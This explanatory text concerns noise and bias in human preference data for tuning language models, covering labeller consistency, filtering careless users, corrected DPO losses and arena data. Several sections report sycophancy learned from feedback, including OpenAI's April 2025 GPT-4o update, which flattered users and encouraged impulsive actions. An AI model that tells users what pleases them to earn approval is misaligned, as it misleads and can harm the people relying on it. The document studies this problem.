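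In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were least consistent where they had first called a response only slightly better. Ignoring ties, we would expect 68% agreement if people chose against their own preference 20% of the time, and a true split of 67–33 would then appear as 60–40 in the labels. The sample is small, and consistency depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated how similar two responses were repeated their exact rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

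People can be consistently wrong. Someone who believes that the Earth's shadow causes the moon's phases will pick the wrong explanation both times, so factual disagreements need checking against a source. An unclear prompt can also divide people consistently if each person sticks to one reading. A team can test for this by rewriting the prompt to rule out one reading and collecting new labels. If the disagreement disappears, the wording caused it.

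The overlap between labellers in Community Alignment shows where people disagree, but the paper doesn't describe asking anyone to judge the same pair twice. A team with a dataset of 10,000 labels could check how consistent its labellers are by sending 500 pairs back to the same people after a few days. This would add 5% to the labelling and measure consistency to within about 4 percentage points.

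## Choices made by users of chat products

Users of chat products can supply huge numbers of comparisons. ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers to one message and asks which they prefer, and Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures for each prompt. According to Lambert, some products use these choices for training, while others only use them to compare models. A developer can't send these users the same pair twice to see whether they repeat their choices, as it can with paid labellers.

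Like Anthropic's crowdworkers, users judge replies to their own messages. Their prompts also come from real needs, so someone who asks why a spreadsheet formula fails can try the fix each reply suggests.

Users of chat products get no instructions on whether accuracy matters more than friendliness. Nobody has tested their judgement, and they face no penalty for a careless click. Lambert reproduces a comparison that ChatGPT once showed him, in which the two answers were so similar in content that even a careful choice would provide little information. He also notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, so opinions of a model can depend on more than its text.

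### Estimating who chooses carefully

The usual checks on attention don't work in a chat product, because a company can't hide test questions among prompts that users write themselves or require users to answer the same question again. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than careless ones do.

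The procedure has five steps.

1. For each message, draw one answer from the stronger model, A, and one from the weaker model, B.
2. Record which answer the user picks, and keep each user's choices together.
3. Have engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs to find out how often careful people prefer A.
4. Estimate each user's attentiveness from how often they picked A.
5. Train only on the choices of the more attentive users.

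The fourth step assumes that each user $j$ has a fixed attentiveness $\eta_j$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the user always chooses carefully, and at 0 the user tosses a coin. If careful people prefer A with probability $\mu$, then

$$P(\text{user } j \text{ picks A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $\mu = 0.9$, a fully attentive user picks A 90% of the time, a half-attentive one 70% and a coin-tosser 50%.

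One user's record is noisy, so Cai and Li combine it with information about attentiveness from other users' records. Their algorithm starts with a guess at how attentiveness varies across users and uses it to estimate each user's level. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the values converge.

Suppose that $\mu$ is 0.74 and that half of all users are fully attentive while the rest click at random. A user who picks A in 7 of 10 comparisons then has a 69% probability of being attentive, and one who picks A in 35 of 50 has a 98% probability. The method therefore needs many comparisons from each user, which may take a long time to collect if the product asks only occasionally.

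When both samples come from the same model, as in the basic protocol, a user's choices don't show whether the user is attentive. A careful user picks the first sample half the time, because it is the better one half the time, but a user who clicks at random does too. In the formula, $\mu$ is then 0.5, the last term is zero, and every user has a 50% chance of picking each sample.

The expert labels in the third step matter because users' choices alone can't separate attentiveness from the difference between the models. If users pick A 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive and A slightly better ($\mu = 0.6$), or A may always be better and their attentiveness only 0.2.

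### What the filter did to the tuned model

Cai and Li had no real users, so they simulated 400, each making 50 choices. For each choice, a reward model picked the better answer, but a coin toss replaced its pick at a rate that depended on the user's attentiveness. Cai and Li then tuned Qwen 2.5 7B with DPO twice, once on all the choices and once on only those from the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness.

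The experiments covered two sets of prompts and two mixes of users. Filtering raised the tuned model's win rate against the untuned one by 1 to 6 points in all four cases. Scores on a general knowledge test and school mathematics also rose slightly.

Another experiment varied the two models that wrote the answers. The table gives win rates against the untuned model.

| Models that wrote the answers | Careful choices for the first model | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
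|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and a Llama 8B model | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

With two samples from Qwen 7B, the filter didn't help. Removing the users who were actually inattentive would have added 8 points, so careless choices did harm the tuned model, but the collector had no way to identify those users.

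Careless users are easiest to find when one model is far stronger than the other, but DPO tends to learn less from such unequal pairs. Cai and Li favour a moderate difference for this reason, although the win rates after filtering were the same. The best cut-off also depends on how many users are careless. When more of them are, a stricter filter works better, until too little data remains.

The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, but real users won't. When everyone makes the same number of choices, ranking users by estimated attentiveness is the same as ranking them by how often they pick model A. If A writes briefly and B writes in detail, a careful user who likes detail will often pick B, and the filter will classify that user as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which could help if the groups reflect differences in taste.

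### What random errors do to the labels

If a fraction $e$ of labels is reversed at random, a true choice probability $p$ appears in the data as

$$p' = p(1-2e) + e.$$

Suppose 90 of 100 people prefer the first answer, and a fifth of each group clicks the answer they don't prefer by mistake. Then 72 of the 90 click the first answer, as do 2 of the other 10, so it gets 74% of the clicks. Cai and Li's formula describes the same process, with $\eta = 1 - 2e$, where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness and $e$ is the share of mistaken clicks. A user with an attentiveness of 0.6 guesses 40% of the time, and half of those guesses are wrong, so a fifth of their clicks are mistaken.

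Reversing 20% of labels makes a 90% preference look like 74%. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward model then learns a score gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20. Large gaps shrink more than small ones, and no gap can exceed 1.39, because even a unanimous preference looks like 80%.

If fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the better answer still wins most of the recorded choices, and more data can make up for the errors. When a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, detecting a slight preference takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as it would without errors. This is 2.8 times as many when 20% are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

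### Reversing labels on purpose

Real datasets usually have one label per pair, and a model can learn individual labelling mistakes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, measured the damage by reversing labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data and a set of Reddit summaries. They tuned Llama 3.2 3B on each version and used GPT-5 to compare each tuned model's responses with the SFT model's.

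| Labels reversed | DPO, dialogue | Corrected loss, dialogue | DPO, summaries | Corrected loss, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 72.2% | 86.3% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 90.4% | 64.6% | 85.3% |
| 40% | 69.8% | 85.6% | 56.1% | 77.2% |

Plain DPO lost 5 to 8 points with 20% of the labels reversed and about 16 with 40%. The original labels already contained errors, so the true error rates were higher than 20% and 40%. If 25% were wrong to begin with, reversing 20% at random brings the total to 35%, and reversing 40% brings it to 45%.

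Other experiments found the same weakness. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that reversing 10% to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset made every method worse, and that plain DPO was highly sensitive to the reversals. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) varied the chance of a reversal from pair to pair, which is more realistic because people make more mistakes when two answers are close. DPO and a related method, SimPO, again deteriorated fastest.

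*RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model had flagged as wrong, 25% in Anthropic's data and 20% in the summary data. DPO on the edited labels gave higher win rates than DPO on the originals. Many of the original labels may well have been mistakes, but reversing every label that conflicts with a model's judgement also makes the data more uniform, which could make it easier to learn from even if some of the changes were wrong.

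### Correcting for random errors

DPO puts the most weight on pairs that the policy ranks against their label, and mislabelled pairs often end up in this group. The corrected loss in the table limits their influence. If $\Delta$ is the gap that the policy puts between the chosen and the rejected response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\Delta) + a}{\exp(\Delta) + 1},$$

where $a$ is the assumed error rate divided by one minus that rate. With $a = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. With an assumed error rate of 20%, $a$ is 0.25. If the policy then puts the chosen response 3 points behind, the weight on the pair falls from 0.95 to 0.12, so training largely ignores it.

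This loss beat DPO at every error rate, but some of the gain may come from keeping the policy from fitting the data too closely, rather than from correcting wrong labels. On the summaries with no added errors, it raised the win rate from 72.2% to 86.3%, while IPO, which has no correction for wrong labels, reached 86.5%.

The derivation also assumes that each pair has one answer that everyone would prefer if nobody made mistakes. If people really are split 60–40, the method treats the minority's choices as errors.

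Deciding which particular labels are wrong is harder still. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how accurately anyone can judge whether a single label is reversed. If reversed and correct labels are equally common, someone who knows the exact score gap between two responses would still misjudge 27% of labels when the gap is 1, and 5% when it is 3. Finding every reversed label among 10,000 would require gaps of around 9 points, at which people would prefer the better response 99.99% of the time.

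Luo and colleagues' own method identifies only the clearest cases of mislabelling. It gives each comparison a weight from 0 to 1. A weight of 1 means the label is trusted, 0.5 means it has no influence, and 0 means training reverses it. The more strongly the policy contradicts the label, the lower the weight. They report that the tuned model's win rate did not drop as they raised the share of reversed labels from 10% to 30%, and that the model beat one trained with DPO on the unaltered labels.

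### Errors that point the same way

Users who read carelessly may choose by what they can see at a glance, such as length, neat headings or a confident tone, rather than at random. Lambert lists length, formatting and sycophancy among the common biases in preference data, along with prefix bias, in which the opening words of a response influence the choice too much.

Unlike random errors, these biases can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose a user is wrong about something, and one answer politely agrees while the other corrects the mistake. If the agreeing answer is worse by 0.5 points, users would choose it 38% of the time on quality alone, or 43% of the time with 20% random errors. But if agreement adds the equivalent of 1 point, users would choose it 62% of the time, and collecting more labels would make the wrong result more certain.

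Tuning then exaggerates the bias, just as it exaggerates a majority's taste. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and flattering answers have a learned advantage of 0.5 points, a model that flattered users in 5% of its answers before tuning would do so in 89% afterwards.

Filters for careless users don't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose model A is stronger but also writes longer answers. Someone who always clicks on the longer answer will pick A nearly every time, so Cai and Li's method would rank that person among the most attentive users. The corrected losses have a similar weakness. Once the policy has learned the majority's bias, the labels that contradict the policy are those of the people who didn't share that bias.

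The best-documented cases of human bias passing to a tuned model come from paid labelling. The GPT-2 labellers' shortcut led a model to copy, and the labellers' preference for longer summaries carried over to OpenAI's later summarisers. A preference for confident tone may carry over in the same way, since Anthropic's reward model once scored a fluent but wrong answer above an admission of ignorance. Users of a product have no guidelines that might counteract such habits, so their choices could well be more biased than paid labellers', but Lambert gives no measurements.

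According to Lambert, length and formatting habits are easier to detect and reduce during training than sycophancy. A program can count words and bullet points, but recognising flattery requires knowing what the user believes and whether that belief is true. A company could estimate users' bias towards agreeable answers by having trained labellers judge a sample of the pairs that users had already compared. If, for example, users chose the agreeable answer 62% of the time and the labellers chose it only 38% of the time, the company should not train on the users' choices without adjusting for the bias. This check works only for prompts that an outsider can judge, which excludes some of the prompts that make user data valuable.

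### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of user feedback involved ratings of single answers rather than pairs. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI writes that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

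The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data.

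A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower on the main reward and 2 points higher on user feedback. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and feedback for 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points.

A thumbs-up also contains less information than a comparison. It doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a franker answer, because the user never saw one. Flattery can't affect the choice between two answers that flatter the user equally, but if one flatters more, the user may choose it for that reason, just as they may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up.

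OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, and their thumbs ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons and product usage looked good. If users like flattery, however, a flattering model will score well on these measures in testing as well as in training. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it.

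OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. Unlike more user data, these measures add judgements that don't share the users' bias. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help when people regret following flattering advice, but some may stay satisfied with it for a long time. Neither statement includes results showing how well the remedies work.

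### Training on public arena comparisons

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. The votes produce a widely followed ranking, and developers can obtain some of the data for training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) tested how much that data helps.

Researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere, using the same settings and amount of training and varying only the share of arena data. The rest of the training data came from Cohere's own collection of examples for following instructions, mathematics, code and other languages.

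| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena-Hard prompts come from Arena's visitors, and in this experiment GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on arena data improves a model's performance on the arena but not its general ability.

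The first half of that conclusion is well supported. Arena's visitors also repeat themselves, which favours developers with access to recent data. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.)

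The second half is less certain. A model that learned to write clearer explanations would improve on Arena-Hard but not necessarily on MMLU, where it only has to pick the right option. A more direct test of whether the gain carries over would use open-ended prompts from people who don't visit Arena, who may ask for quite different things. Software developers are overrepresented among Arena's visitors, and a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

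The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure what users' choices contribute to preference tuning. The gain may have come mostly from the prompts, which resemble those in the test. To find out, the researchers would have to run DPO twice on the same arena prompts and responses, once with the visitors' votes and once with labels from trained annotators.
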